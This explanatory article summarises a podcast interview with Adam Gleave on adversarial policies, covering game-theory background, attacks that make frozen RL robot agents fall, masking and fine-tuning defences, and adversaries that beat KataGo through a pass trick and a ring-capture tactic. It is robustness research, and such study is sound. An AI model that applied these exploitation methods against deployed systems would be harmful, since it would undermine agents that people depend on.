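# AXRP Episode 1: Adam Gleave on adversarial policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

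## The interview and the ideas it assumes

The first episode of the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP) is an interview with the machine learning researcher Adam Gleave about a way of defeating game-playing AI agents. Daniel Filan, the host, released it on 11 December 2020 along with two other episodes (AXRP, 2020). "X-risk" is short for existential risk. In each episode, Filan talks with a researcher about a piece of their work, why they did it, and how it might make an existential catastrophe from AI less likely. Filan describes such a catastrophe on the podcast's *About* page as "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential".

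The episode is about *Adversarial Policies* (2019), by Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis, Cody Wild, Neel Kant, Sergey Levine and Stuart Russell. They took simulated robots that had learned to play two-player games well, and trained opponents that beat them while hardly playing the game at all. Gleave was then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, advised by Russell. He completed his doctorate in 2022 and now heads FAR.AI, an AI safety research institute he co-founded, according to his own biography, *Adam Gleave*. Filan was also a doctoral student, in the same Berkeley research group as Gleave, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The guests on the other two launch episodes, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch, were CHAI researchers too, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021).

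The paper was more than a year and a half old when the episode came out. Gleave and his coauthors posted a preprint in May 2019 and submitted it to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, CHAI (2019) reported that month. They gave a talk on it in June at ICML, another large conference, according to CHAI. The paper appeared that winter in a NeurIPS workshop on deep reinforcement learning. In early December, the conference ICLR accepted it for its 2020 meeting, according to CHAI's acceptance notice (2019). Gleave's website lists *Adversarial Policies* (2020) under April 2020, when that meeting opened.

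Gleave tells Filan that he presented the paper at ICLR "a couple of months ago". Neither of them gives the date of the interview, but they probably spoke around the middle of 2020, some months before the release. When Gleave hopes to have a paper on defences ready "in a few months", he is therefore probably counting from the summer of 2020.

### Policies, games and equilibria

Filan and Gleave talk as specialists and leave most of their terms undefined. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes. A thermostat has a simple policy, which is to turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A policy, written π, either assigns one action to each state of the world or gives a probability π(a | s) for each action a in each state s. A poker player who bluffs with one weak hand in five is following a policy of the second kind. In Gleave's work every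 policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights. It takes in numbers that describe the positions of the robots' bodies and outputs numbers that control its own robot's joints.

*Reinforcement learning* sets those weights by trial and error, so that the policy collects as much reward as it can. Consider a program that is learning Pong, the early video game of table tennis. It receives +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. At first it moves its paddle more or less at random. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that moves which tended to come before won points become more probable. The quantity to maximise is usually a discounted sum of rewards,

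r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is a number slightly below 1, so that a reward now counts for a little more than the same reward later. Nobody tells the program where the paddle ought to go. Nor does anything in this procedure check how the policy behaves in situations that never came up in training. Researchers call such situations *off-distribution*.

In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Chess and penalty kicks are zero-sum, but driving is not, because both drivers lose if they crash. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because in a partly cooperative activity like driving, even the best possible policy may be open to exploitation. A reckless driver can force a sensible one to give way, even though the sensible driver has made no mistake. Losing to an odd opponent in such a setting would therefore be little evidence that a policy is flawed.

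Rock-paper-scissors is enough to explain the remaining terms from game theory. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If a player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, someone who always throws paper against this player wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of ½ − ¼ = ¼ per round. Always throwing rock averages 0, and always throwing scissors averages −¼. Always throwing paper is therefore the *best response*, the policy that does best against this particular opponent. It is a bad policy in general, since anybody who notices it will start throwing scissors.

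A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are at equilibrium when both choose each shape at random a third of the time. Any strategy played against such a player averages a score of zero. In two-player zero-sum games, a player who keeps to an equilibrium policy is guaranteed to do no worse on average than the equilibrium result, however strange the opponent. A policy's *exploitability* is how much it loses to its worst-case opponent compared with perfect play. It is ¼ per round for the player who favours rock and zero for the player who mixes the three shapes evenly.

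An equilibrium can also be *local*, meaning it is stable against small changes but not against large ones. Suppose a penalty kicker waits for the goalkeeper to dive and then shoots to the other side. The goalkeeper may gain nothing by diving slightly earlier or later, and the kicker may have no small improvement to make either, but the goalkeeper might do much better by not diving at all. An algorithm that improves a policy in small steps can settle at such an equilibrium and never find the better alternative.

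Rock-paper-scissors is also the standard example of a *non-transitive* game: rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. In a transitive game, one can rank all policies so that higher-ranked ones beat lower-ranked ones. Most sports look roughly transitive, because professionals reliably beat amateurs in football and sumo wrestling. Gleave and colleagues write that their own robot games also seem transitive at first sight.

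All the robots they attacked had learned by *self-play*, which means training against copies or earlier versions of themselves, or against a partner that learns alongside them. A Go program can play both colours and learn from the results, so it always faces an opponent of its own standard. When the two sides have different roles, as in a penalty shootout, a kicker and a goalkeeper can train together. Gleave mentions AlphaGo and AlphaStar, DeepMind's programs for Go and the strategy game StarCraft II, as well-known systems that relied on self-play. Self-play also seems likely to make an agent hard to beat, because the agent spends its whole training against something that is trying to beat it.

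### Attacks on what a model sees

The other half of the background comes from image recognition. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a machine learning model err. Gleave brings up the best-known case, a photograph of a panda, in his first answer to Filan. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the photograph in a way that people could not see. Google's image classifier GoogLeNet had classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence, but it classified the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Gleave (2023) also uses these figures to introduce the subject in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides.

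Gleave loosely describes the change as "white noise". It looks like noise, but Goodfellow and colleagues calculated it from the network itself. Let x be the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J(θ, x, y) the cost, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the cost. The attacker moves every pixel value by the same tiny amount ε in its harmful direction:

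η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The altered image is x + η. For the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.007 to match the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. They called the procedure the *fast gradient sign method*.

Changes this small can have a large effect because there are so many of them and they all push the output in the same direction. Suppose a model only multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an image has 100,000 pixel values, every weight has a size of 0.01, and the attacker shifts each value by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 7. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.02. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they share this weakness because designers make them nearly linear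 so that they are easier to train. The attacker's effect on the total also grows with the number of input values, which gives some reason to expect trouble wherever an attacker can influence many numbers at once.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy, *adversarial training*, in which the model trains further on the attacks that beat it. One network for recognising handwritten digits got 89.4% of the adversarial examples wrong, while a network of the same kind got 17.9% wrong after adversarial training. Training on random noise of the same magnitude, instead of on optimised disturbances, gave almost no protection, and the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%.

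In 2017 two groups independently extended the method from classifiers to agents. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked policies they had trained on four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders, with three reinforcement learning algorithms. They treated the action the policy rated highest as the correct one, since a game provides no correct labels, and altered each screen image to make that action less likely. In many cases, changes of 0.001 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record, cut the agent's score by half or more.

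Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel. The best attack then altered a few pixels a great deal, and in Pong it amounted to drawing a fake ball below the real one. In another test, the attacker had no access to the target network, so they computed the changes on a separate policy they had trained for the same game. This attack was weaker but still lowered scores substantially in most of the games.

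In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) worked only with Pong and one training algorithm, but made two comparisons that bear on Gleave's later work. They first compared calculated changes with random noise. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did the agent little harm, while calculated changes defeated it at far lower levels, so its failure under attack was more specific than confusion at an unfamiliar picture. They also compared ways of timing the changes. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 times in a game, was not very effective. Altering about 120 frames worked much better when they chose moments when the agent's own estimate of its coming reward was high, just before it was likely to score. Because an agent acts over time, an attacker can wait for the moment when an error does the most damage.

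Gleave accepts these results but disputes the *threat model*, the assumption about what an attacker can do. Nearly all the earlier work assumed an attacker who edits the model's input directly, within some limit on the size of the edit. Gleave calls this the "Lp-norm" threat model, after the family of mathematical measures that express the limit. He tells Filan that nobody can normally write arbitrary noise into a robot's sensors, and that a person with that much control over the robot would have much easier ways of breaking it. The paper gives two everyday examples. Pedestrians and other drivers affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but they cannot alter pixels at will or make a building vanish. A trader can place orders that will show up in a rival program's market data, but cannot change other people's orders.

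The objection does not apply to every attack on images. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes adversarial pictures that still fooled a classifier after being printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone, and Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might mislead a self-driving car. Such an attacker doesn't need access to the camera. Gleave's point is strongest against attacks that alter the agent's screen while it plays, the kind both groups tested in 2017.

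Other drivers, traders and goalkeepers can change what an agent observes only through their own actions. Gleave and colleagues limited their attacker to the same kind of influence over the victim's input. The attacker controlled a second player in the same game, whose body had to obey the simulator's physics. The interview is about whether one agent can make another fail merely by acting in the same world.

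## What an adversarial policy is, and how the experiments show it

An *adversarial policy* wins by making one particular opponent malfunction rather than by playing the game well. In *Adversarial Policies*, the player under attack is the *victim* and the player that the attacker trains is the *adversary*. The attacker can play as many games against the victim as they like and see what it does, but they cannot see its weights or the intermediate numbers its network computes, or edit its input. The victim has finished training, and its policy stays fixed.

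That last assumption helps the attacker a lot. Gleave says in the interview that he would probably do badly at chess too if an opponent could play him repeatedly and wipe his memory after each game. But he and his coauthors think the assumption is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults.

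Filan asks how different this is from editing the victim's input, since the input consists largely of joint positions and the adversary chooses where to put its joints. Gleave answers that the adversary's choice is much narrower. Limbs can't pass through each other in the simulator, and each joint has a limited range. The adversary also has to obey the rules of the game. For instance, a goalkeeper that leaves the goal area loses at once.

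### From two players to one

Formally, the contest is a *Markov game*. At each time step, the game is in some state s, the adversary takes an action a, and the victim takes an action b. A transition function T(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability of each next state s′. Both players then receive rewards, which depend on what has happened and on both actions.

Learning in such a game is hard when both players keep changing. If the victim's policy πᵥ is fixed, however, its actions are just one more source of chance in the adversary's surroundings, and one can average over them. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, a later study of the same attack, write the result out in full:

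Tₐ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b πᵥ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

Suppose that in some state the victim, a runner, steps left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. If its opponent lies down, a step to the left makes the runner stumble half the time and a step to the right never does. Lying down therefore has a 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 chance of making the runner stumble. The opponent can treat the runner's behavior as part of the environment, like gravity or friction.

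The adversary's reward incorporates the victim's action in the same way. This leaves a one-player problem, in which the attacker looks for the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of the adversary's rewards. The exact solution would be the best response to this victim. Even an attacker who knows the game's physics perfectly cannot calculate it, because Tₐ contains the unknown policy πᵥ. They can only approach it by trial and error, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do. As Bui and colleagues point out, a policy found this way may be useless against anyone else, like always throwing paper in rock-paper-scissors.

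### The games, the victims and the attack

The victims came from OpenAI. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, had trained simulated robots to compete with each other and published the finished policies. Gleave tells Filan that he and his coauthors preferred these to victims of their own so that nobody could blame the results on poor training. They used four of the games:

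- In *Kick and Defend*, a penalty shootout between two humanoid robots, the kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins.
- In *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to prevent it.
- In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by still standing after the other has fallen.
- *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged robots.

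Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The runner in You Shall Not Pass has a plain network that reacts only to the current moment. The victims in the other games have recurrent networks, which carry some memory from one time step to the next.

Bansal and colleagues trained the players in pairs, each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. (Gleave recalls 500 million to two billion in the interview.) They also rewarded the defending players for staying on their feet. A successful blocker earned 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and nothing if it was not, and a successful goalkeeper earned a bonus of 500 for standing. The reward in the later attack had no such term, so an adversary in these two games could lie down without penalty.

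Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that had also trained the victims. PPO limits how much a single update can change the policy. The adversary started from random weights and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training lasted 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train any victim. This took about 8 hours on four processor cores, and Gleave tells Filan that it takes "under 24 hours" on a desktop PC.

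Gleave had not expected this to work. A beginner that gets no reward until it beats a skilled opponent might win too rarely to learn anything, which is why Bansal and colleagues had given their players extra rewards for standing and moving early in training. Gleave credits his coauthor Michael Dennis with stubbornly trying it anyway.

### How often the adversaries won

The clearest result came from You Shall Not Pass. OpenAI's blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversary stopped it in 86%, without standing up or touching the runner. It fell in a contorted position, and the runner fell over too. The adversarial goalkeepers in Kick and Defend also lay on the ground, and they beat most of the kickers more often than normal goalkeepers did. The runner and the blocker it trained with cannot have reached an equilibrium, because the blocker could gain so much by changing its policy.

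In Sumo Humans, an adversary loses if it lies down, so the adversaries learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. This worked very well against one victim, which fell over while trying to tackle the adversary in 88% of games. The adversaries won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less than the best normal opponents did. In Sumo Ants, the attack mostly failed.

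The sumo results also depend on a change to the rules. Bansal and colleagues had counted a game as a draw if a player fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss for the player that fell, because otherwise an adversary could not win without contact. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* that draws also cause a problem for the method. In OpenAI's sumo games both players lose 1,000 points in a draw, so the game is not strictly zero-sum, and an adversary that raises its own reward does not necessarily lower the victim's. Guo and colleagues therefore trained their adversaries to maximise the difference between the two players' rewards, and these adversaries won more often.

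When Bui and colleagues reran the original attack as a baseline for their own method, it was weaker. The adversary won 56% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 38% for the normal blocker. In Kick and Defend it won 48%, compared with 28%, and in Sumo Ants only 10%, compared with 39%. The set-ups must have differed, because even OpenAI's own two players got a different result against each other. Gleave and colleagues also reported the best of five training runs for each victim, which may explain part of the gap. The effect went in the same direction in both studies, but 86% looks like the upper end of what the method achieves.

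The adversaries also had the easier role in both games with unequal roles. A goalkeeper or a blocker wins by default if the other player does nothing useful. When Filan asks whether a kicker could attack a goalkeeper the same way, Gleave replies that his team tried both in early experiments and concentrated on the adversarial goalkeeper because it worked better. An adversarial kicker would first have to make the goalkeeper fail and then still score, and reinforcement learning is bad at finding such two-stage plans. He suspects that adversarial kickers exist but are harder to train.

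### Was it only the strangeness?

People might also hesitate if a goalkeeper collapsed and wriggled on the ground. The victims had trained against opponents that mostly tried to play, so perhaps any sufficiently odd behaviour would have defeated them. Gleave and colleagues tested this by pitting the victims against two simple opponents, one that moved at random and one that exerted no force and collapsed. Both behave very unlike a good player, but nobody had optimised them against the victim.

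In You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, these opponents won less than 1% of the time, so strangeness alone cannot explain the adversarial blocker's 86% win rate. In Kick and Defend, however, they won 30% to 50% of games. Gleave uses the goalkeeper as his main example in the interview, and tells Filan that a random goalkeeper did not have the same effect on the kicker. The adversarial goalkeepers did better than the random ones, but a kicker can fail against a goalkeeper that does nothing, if only by missing the goal, so the runner in You Shall Not Pass is a much clearer example.

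Gleave also says that the victims were "quite robust" to being pushed. Bansal and colleagues had replaced a sumo player's view of its opponent with zeros and exposed it to a simulated wind that was absent from its training. Under the weakest wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 out of a possible 500 time steps, while a robot trained only to walk lasted 179. Under the strongest wind, which was three times as powerful, the averages were 123 and 95. The sumo player was clearly steadier than the walker, but "quite robust" overstates how well it withstood the stronger winds.

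### Blindfolding the victim

An adversary might still have won by getting in the way, or by being good at the game in a way that people failed to recognise. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a *masked victim*. They left the victim's weights unchanged but replaced the part of its input that describes the opponent with a fixed value, typical of the opponent's position at the start of a game, so the victim acts as if its opponent never moved. If an adversary wins by physical obstruction, masking should not help the victim, and might well make it do worse.

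In You Shall Not Pass, which has no draws, the blocking side won the following shares of games:

| | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The top row is expected, since a runner that cannot see a competent blocker runs into it more often. In the bottom row, the same blindfold raises the runner's win rate from 14% to 99%. The adversary's body was as much in the way as before and only the runner's information about it had changed, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner observed. The pattern was similar but weaker in the other games.

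Bui and colleagues did the reverse and blinded the attacking side. When the blocker in You Shall Not Pass could not see the runner, the normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, while the adversary's fell only from 56% to 48%. The adversary mostly didn't need to watch where the runner was going, as a normal blocker must, which again suggests that it was not blocking in any ordinary sense.

The four results in the table also form a cycle. The normal runner beats the normal blocker (53% of games), the normal blocker beats the masked runner (78%), the masked runner beats the adversary (99%), and the adversary beats the normal runner (86%). No ranking can fit all four results, so the game is non-transitive.

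The runner did much better against the adversary when its view of the opponent was masked. Extra information never hurts an ideal reasoner on average, because it can ignore the information. But the runner had learned to react to its opponent's position, which helped against normal blockers, and had not learned when to stop.

### Inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also looked at the victims' *activations*, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They recorded 128 activations at each of 20,000 time steps while a victim played a normal opponent, then fitted a *Gaussian mixture model* to them. This model describes the data as 20 overlapping bell-shaped clusters and gives the likelihood of any new set of activations. A low likelihood means that the network is in a state it rarely or never enters during normal play.

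The adversaries produced the least likely activations. Other normal opponents, which the model had not seen, mostly produced activations about as likely as those of the original opponent. The exception was Sumo Humans, where unfamiliar normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as those of random ones. In a separate two-dimensional map, activations from games against the adversary lay apart from the rest and were more widely scattered.

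In the interview, Gleave says that activations against random opponents were "much more likely" than those against adversaries, but the published comparison shows them as only slightly more likely. The random blocker almost never won. If it made the runner's activations nearly as unusual as the adversary did, then unusual activations cannot be enough to make the runner fall. The adversary must have learned to cause particular unusual activations that lead to bad actions.

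Gleave guesses that the direction a goalkeeper faces might predict where it will dive, so a kicker could learn to step the other way. An adversary that twists its limbs far beyond the normal range might then make the kicker take such a large step that it loses its balance. Gleave adds that nobody understands the mechanism well. The activation analysis cannot confirm his guess because it measures how unusual a state is, not its effect.

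### Humanoids and ants

Attacks on image classifiers seem to grow stronger when the attacker can influence more input values. Gleave and colleagues expected the same for policies and compared sumo between humanoids with sumo between ants. A humanoid adversary controls 24 of the numbers its victim observes, and an ant controls 15. These numbers are the positions of the adversary's joints. (Gleave's range of "10 to 20 dimensions" in the interview is slightly too low for the humanoid.) As expected, the attack worked far less well with ants.

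Gleave points out that ants are also steadier than humanoids, because they have four legs and a low centre of gravity. A humanoid has to keep balancing, while an ant can apply constant force to its joints and stay upright. An adversary that wins by making its victim fall will therefore have more trouble with ants, however many dimensions it controls. Filan proposes matching an adversarial ant against a humanoid victim, which would combine the smaller number of dimensions with the unsteady body. If the ant won often, steadiness would probably be the better explanation. Gleave liked the idea, but OpenAI had not trained any players for mixed matches, so his team would have had to train its own victims.

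Filan also notes that a victim with memory observes a whole sequence of movements, which gives the adversary more ways to influence it than a single position would. That may well help the adversary in some games, but the victim that lost most clearly, the runner in You Shall Not Pass, has no memory.

Gleave suspected that the attack would be hard in very simple simulations, where the victim sees its opponent only as a point with two coordinates. Lim and Soh (2022) tested a similar setup in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained five simulated robots to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human wandered at random on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The robots observed little about the human except its position, which was irrelevant to their task. All five came close to the maximum score.

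Lim and Soh then trained humans to lower the robots' scores. Every robot did much worse against at least one of these adversaries, often because it stopped moving when the human stayed in a small area near the edge of the map. So an adversary can succeed with very few dimensions. But during training, the random human had covered only a small part of its side of the road. When Lim and Soh trained robots with a human that walked further in each direction before turning, and so visited more places, the adversaries no longer had a visible effect.

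This suggests that the number of dimensions matters indirectly. An adversary needs to produce observations that training did not cover, which is possible even with two coordinates if the training is narrow enough. With only two, a designer can cover the missing observations by letting the opponent walk around during training. But training can't cover every posture of a body with 24 joint values, and in self-play the victim sees only the postures that its training partners happened to use.

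### Training the victim against its adversary

Gleave and colleagues tried the obvious defence, adversarial training. They took the runner from You Shall Not Pass and trained it further, or *fine-tuned* it, in two ways. One copy played only against the adversary. The other played against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the work, Gleave (2020) explains that the second copy played half its games against each opponent, over 20 million time steps.

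Both copies learned to deal with the adversary, whose win rate dropped from 87% to around 10%. The copy that had trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against a normal blocker. The other copy kept most of its ability, but the normal blocker now beat it in 57% of games instead of 48%. (The starting figures, 87% and 48%, are each a point higher than in the masking experiment.) The small loss may mean that the original runner relied on features of its opponent's posture that are useful in normal play but easy to manipulate.

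They then repeated the attack by training a new adversary against each of the fine-tuned runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first had against the original runner, and they could also beat the original runner. They won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it.

Gleave takes the change of tactics as a sign that the fine-tuned runners were "meaningfully more robust", though he allows that they might have other undiscovered faults. The win rates don't support this, since a runner loses whether it is tripped or falls over by itself. But the new tactic gives his reading some support, because tripping a runner is a crude way of blocking it, so the new adversaries were at least playing the game. Confusing the runner was apparently no longer easier to learn than obstructing it. The test covered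 only one victim in one game and one further round of attack, which is too little to tell whether repeating the cycle would eventually leave an attacker with no weaknesses to exploit.

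## Why self-play leaves weaknesses, and whether stronger players have them

OpenAI's runner spent hundreds of millions of time steps against a blocker that was trying to stop it, and it still fell over when a blocker lay down. Gleave says this is "probably" because self-play covers so little of the game. Two players that train together meet only behaviour that is currently useful to the other, which is a tiny part of what a humanoid body can do. Since OpenAI rewarded the blocker for staying on its feet, the runner probably got little practice against a competent blocker that lay down.

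The way self-play updates the players may add to the problem. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors each new policy is the best response to the last one. Training then cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each policy beats its predecessor but loses to the one before that. Gleave tells Filan that proofs that self-play converges normally assume a transitive game, or something slightly weaker, which rules out such cycles.

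*Fictitious play*, the older procedure from which self-play descends, deals with cycles by having each player respond to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. In rock-paper-scissors, these averages settle at one third for each shape, which is the equilibrium. But the method relies on each response being a best response, or close to one. In self-play, each player usually trains only briefly before its opponent changes (Gleave gives 100,000 time steps as an example), so it gets only slightly better against that opponent. An adversary that trains for 20 million steps against one fixed victim gets much closer to a best response.

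Small steps can also leave both players at a local equilibrium, and Gleave has some evidence of this. His team used the attack method to further train the victims' normal opponents, which already won many games. These opponents did not improve, but adversaries that started from random weights found the much better policies described above. *Adversarial Policies* suggests that a random start probably lies outside the region from which small improvements lead back to the same equilibrium.

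Filan adds that if a player trains against a copy of itself, the copy has the same blind spots. Gleave agrees, and thinks the same thing could happen to a kicker and a goalkeeper that train together. If neither exploits a certain weakness, neither gains anything by fixing it. He presents this as a possibility, which the experiments did not test. His "best guess" about why the victim falls is that it overreacts to an exaggerated cue, such as a twisted limb.

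Filan also wonders whether much of self-play consists of finding silly tricks against the current opponent and then learning to resist them. Gleave expects so, but says his results cannot settle it.

### The player that resigns

Filan would like to measure how non-transitive a game is, since this might show how vulnerable a policy is without anyone having to train an adversary. Gleave has no good measure, and he explains the difficulty with a thought experiment. A perfect player is given a classifier meant to recognise one particular opponent, and the player resigns whenever the classifier detects that opponent. Even if the opponent is very bad at the game, it can now beat a player that is perfect against everyone else.

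The hopeless opponent now beats the modified player, which beats ordinary players, who beat the hopeless opponent. This is a cycle, even though the rules of the game have not changed. How non-transitive a game looks therefore depends on which policies you consider as well as on the game.

Ordinary testing could easily miss such a flaw. If one opponent in 10,000 triggers the resignation, the player's win rate against randomly chosen opponents falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. But the player is as exploitable as possible, because its worst-case opponent wins every game. Gleave thinks self-play may have "a bit of a similar effect", leaving a small region of policies against which the player fails.

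Gleave suggests training several players from different random starting points and checking for cycles among them. A cycle would be a warning, but finding none would prove little. Training an adversary is a more direct test, though it gives only a lower bound on exploitability. He suspects that his method misses some of the victims' weaknesses, because most changes to a random starting policy bring it no closer to beating a capable victim.

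### Training against more varied opponents

If narrow experience is the problem, more varied opponents should help. Gleave says in the interview that a player who meets randomly selected members of a population would probably be "a bit more robust". Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested this in two simple games. They trained one main player against n opponents with the same kind of network but different random starting weights. They alternated between training the opponents against a fixed main player and training the main player against all the opponents. Every opponent trained for as many time steps as the main player, so the method used n + 1 times as much computation as self-play.

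They then froze the main player and trained new adversaries against it. The main player had trained for 25 million time steps, and the adversaries trained for up to 50 million. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start outscoring a player trained by self-play. They needed almost twice as many against a player that had trained with 80 opponents, but that player took 81 times as much computation to train. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat it too. Players trained by self-play did better against these longer attacks, perhaps because the adversaries' training was less stable against them.

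In the other game, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the target, and an aggressor must work it out by watching the defender. The attack failed until Czempin and Gleave added a communication channel that let each player send the other player one of 50 tokens. The tokens didn't affect movement or reward, so an ideal player would ignore them. The attack also worked with 100 tokens, but not with 10. This supports the idea that an adversary does better when it controls more of the victim's input.

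An adversary in the defender's role now received almost twice the normal reward against self-play victims. Training victims with only two opponents removed nearly all of this advantage, and training with 16 was no better. This defence looks effective and takes little extra compute, but it was tested on a weakness that Czempin and Gleave had created themselves by adding the channel. They suggest that even slightly more varied opponents may be enough to make a player immune to this weakness.

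Experiments with video games are less encouraging. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) compared training methods on five Atari games and a simple volleyball game. The figures below come from *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work. The researchers trained each player for 50,000 games, froze it, and then trained an exploiter against it for 10,000 games. The figures show the exploiter's highest reward per game, averaged over neighbouring games. A perfect player would keep this reward at or below zero.

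| | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | PSRO | Nash-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slime Volleyball | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Boxing | 99.5 | 93.7 | 66.9 | −90.3 |
| Double Dunk | 3.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| Pong | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 | −3.3 |
| Tennis | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 | −0.4 |
| Surround | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The two middle columns show methods that use more varied opponents. Fictitious self-play trains against all of the opponent's earlier versions, and PSRO (policy-space response oracles) trains each new policy against a calculated mixture of earlier ones. Neither was reliably harder to exploit than self-play, and both were easier to exploit in Double Dunk and Pong.

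Nash-DQN, the researchers' own method, did much better without relying on variety. At each step, it estimates the value of every combination of the two players' actions and plays the equilibrium of the resulting table. But the test has limits. These games are symmetric, so a best response would score at least zero, and the negative figures mean that the exploiters failed to find one. When the researchers trained exploiters for five times as long, Nash-DQN proved exploitable in Double Dunk.

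One example of a shared blind spot comes from boxing, where self-play sometimes produced a player that hid in a corner. Hiding worked well against opponents that had never learned to look there. The exploiter learned to reach the corner and won by almost 100 points.

Another comparison in the thesis comes from *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, and uses Street Fighter II. The methods compared include league training, the method behind AlphaStar, in which some members of the population train only to exploit others. New exploiters still beat the best league players in 94% of matches, and their win rates against the other methods ranged from 88% to 100%. But these players were not strong, and the game's built-in opponents could beat most of them, so their failures are little evidence of whether a strong player would have such weaknesses.

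### The attack on KataGo

Gleave tells Filan that his robots are "pretty good kickers" but "not about to win the World Cup", and that he would like to attack something like AlphaGo. He predicts that a neural network playing without searching ahead would still be beatable, however strong it was. He expects the attack to be much harder if the program does search, because the adversary would have to fool it even when it could see the consequences of a bad move. Filan replies that even though he looks ahead when he plays Go, he can lose points to a move that resembles a standard opening but needs a different answer, because he can't foresee the follow-up.

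In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested both predictions on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, one after the other.

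KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses the network to examine possible continuations, and the number of positions it examines before each move is called the number of *visits*. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network plays like a weak professional without search, and that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits.

As in the robot experiments, the adversary started from random weights and trained against a fixed victim. It also searched ahead, with 600 visits per move, and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This required more access than the earlier attack, because the attackers had to be able to run the network on any position. They first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. They also trained it to predict details such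 as who would own each point on the board, so it could learn even from games it lost.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by making it pass too early. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the territory KataGo seemed to control. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and passed. The adversary then passed too and won. Human players would normally agree to remove the scattered stones as dead, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, those stones prevented it from scoring the territory around them. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

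The pass trick depended on the scoring rules, and it stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues also blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. They then repeated the attack on this patched version, and the new adversary found a weakness that did not involve passing.

The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually has plenty of time to save its stones with moves that even a fairly new player might find, but it fails to detect the threat. Its estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% until one move before the capture.

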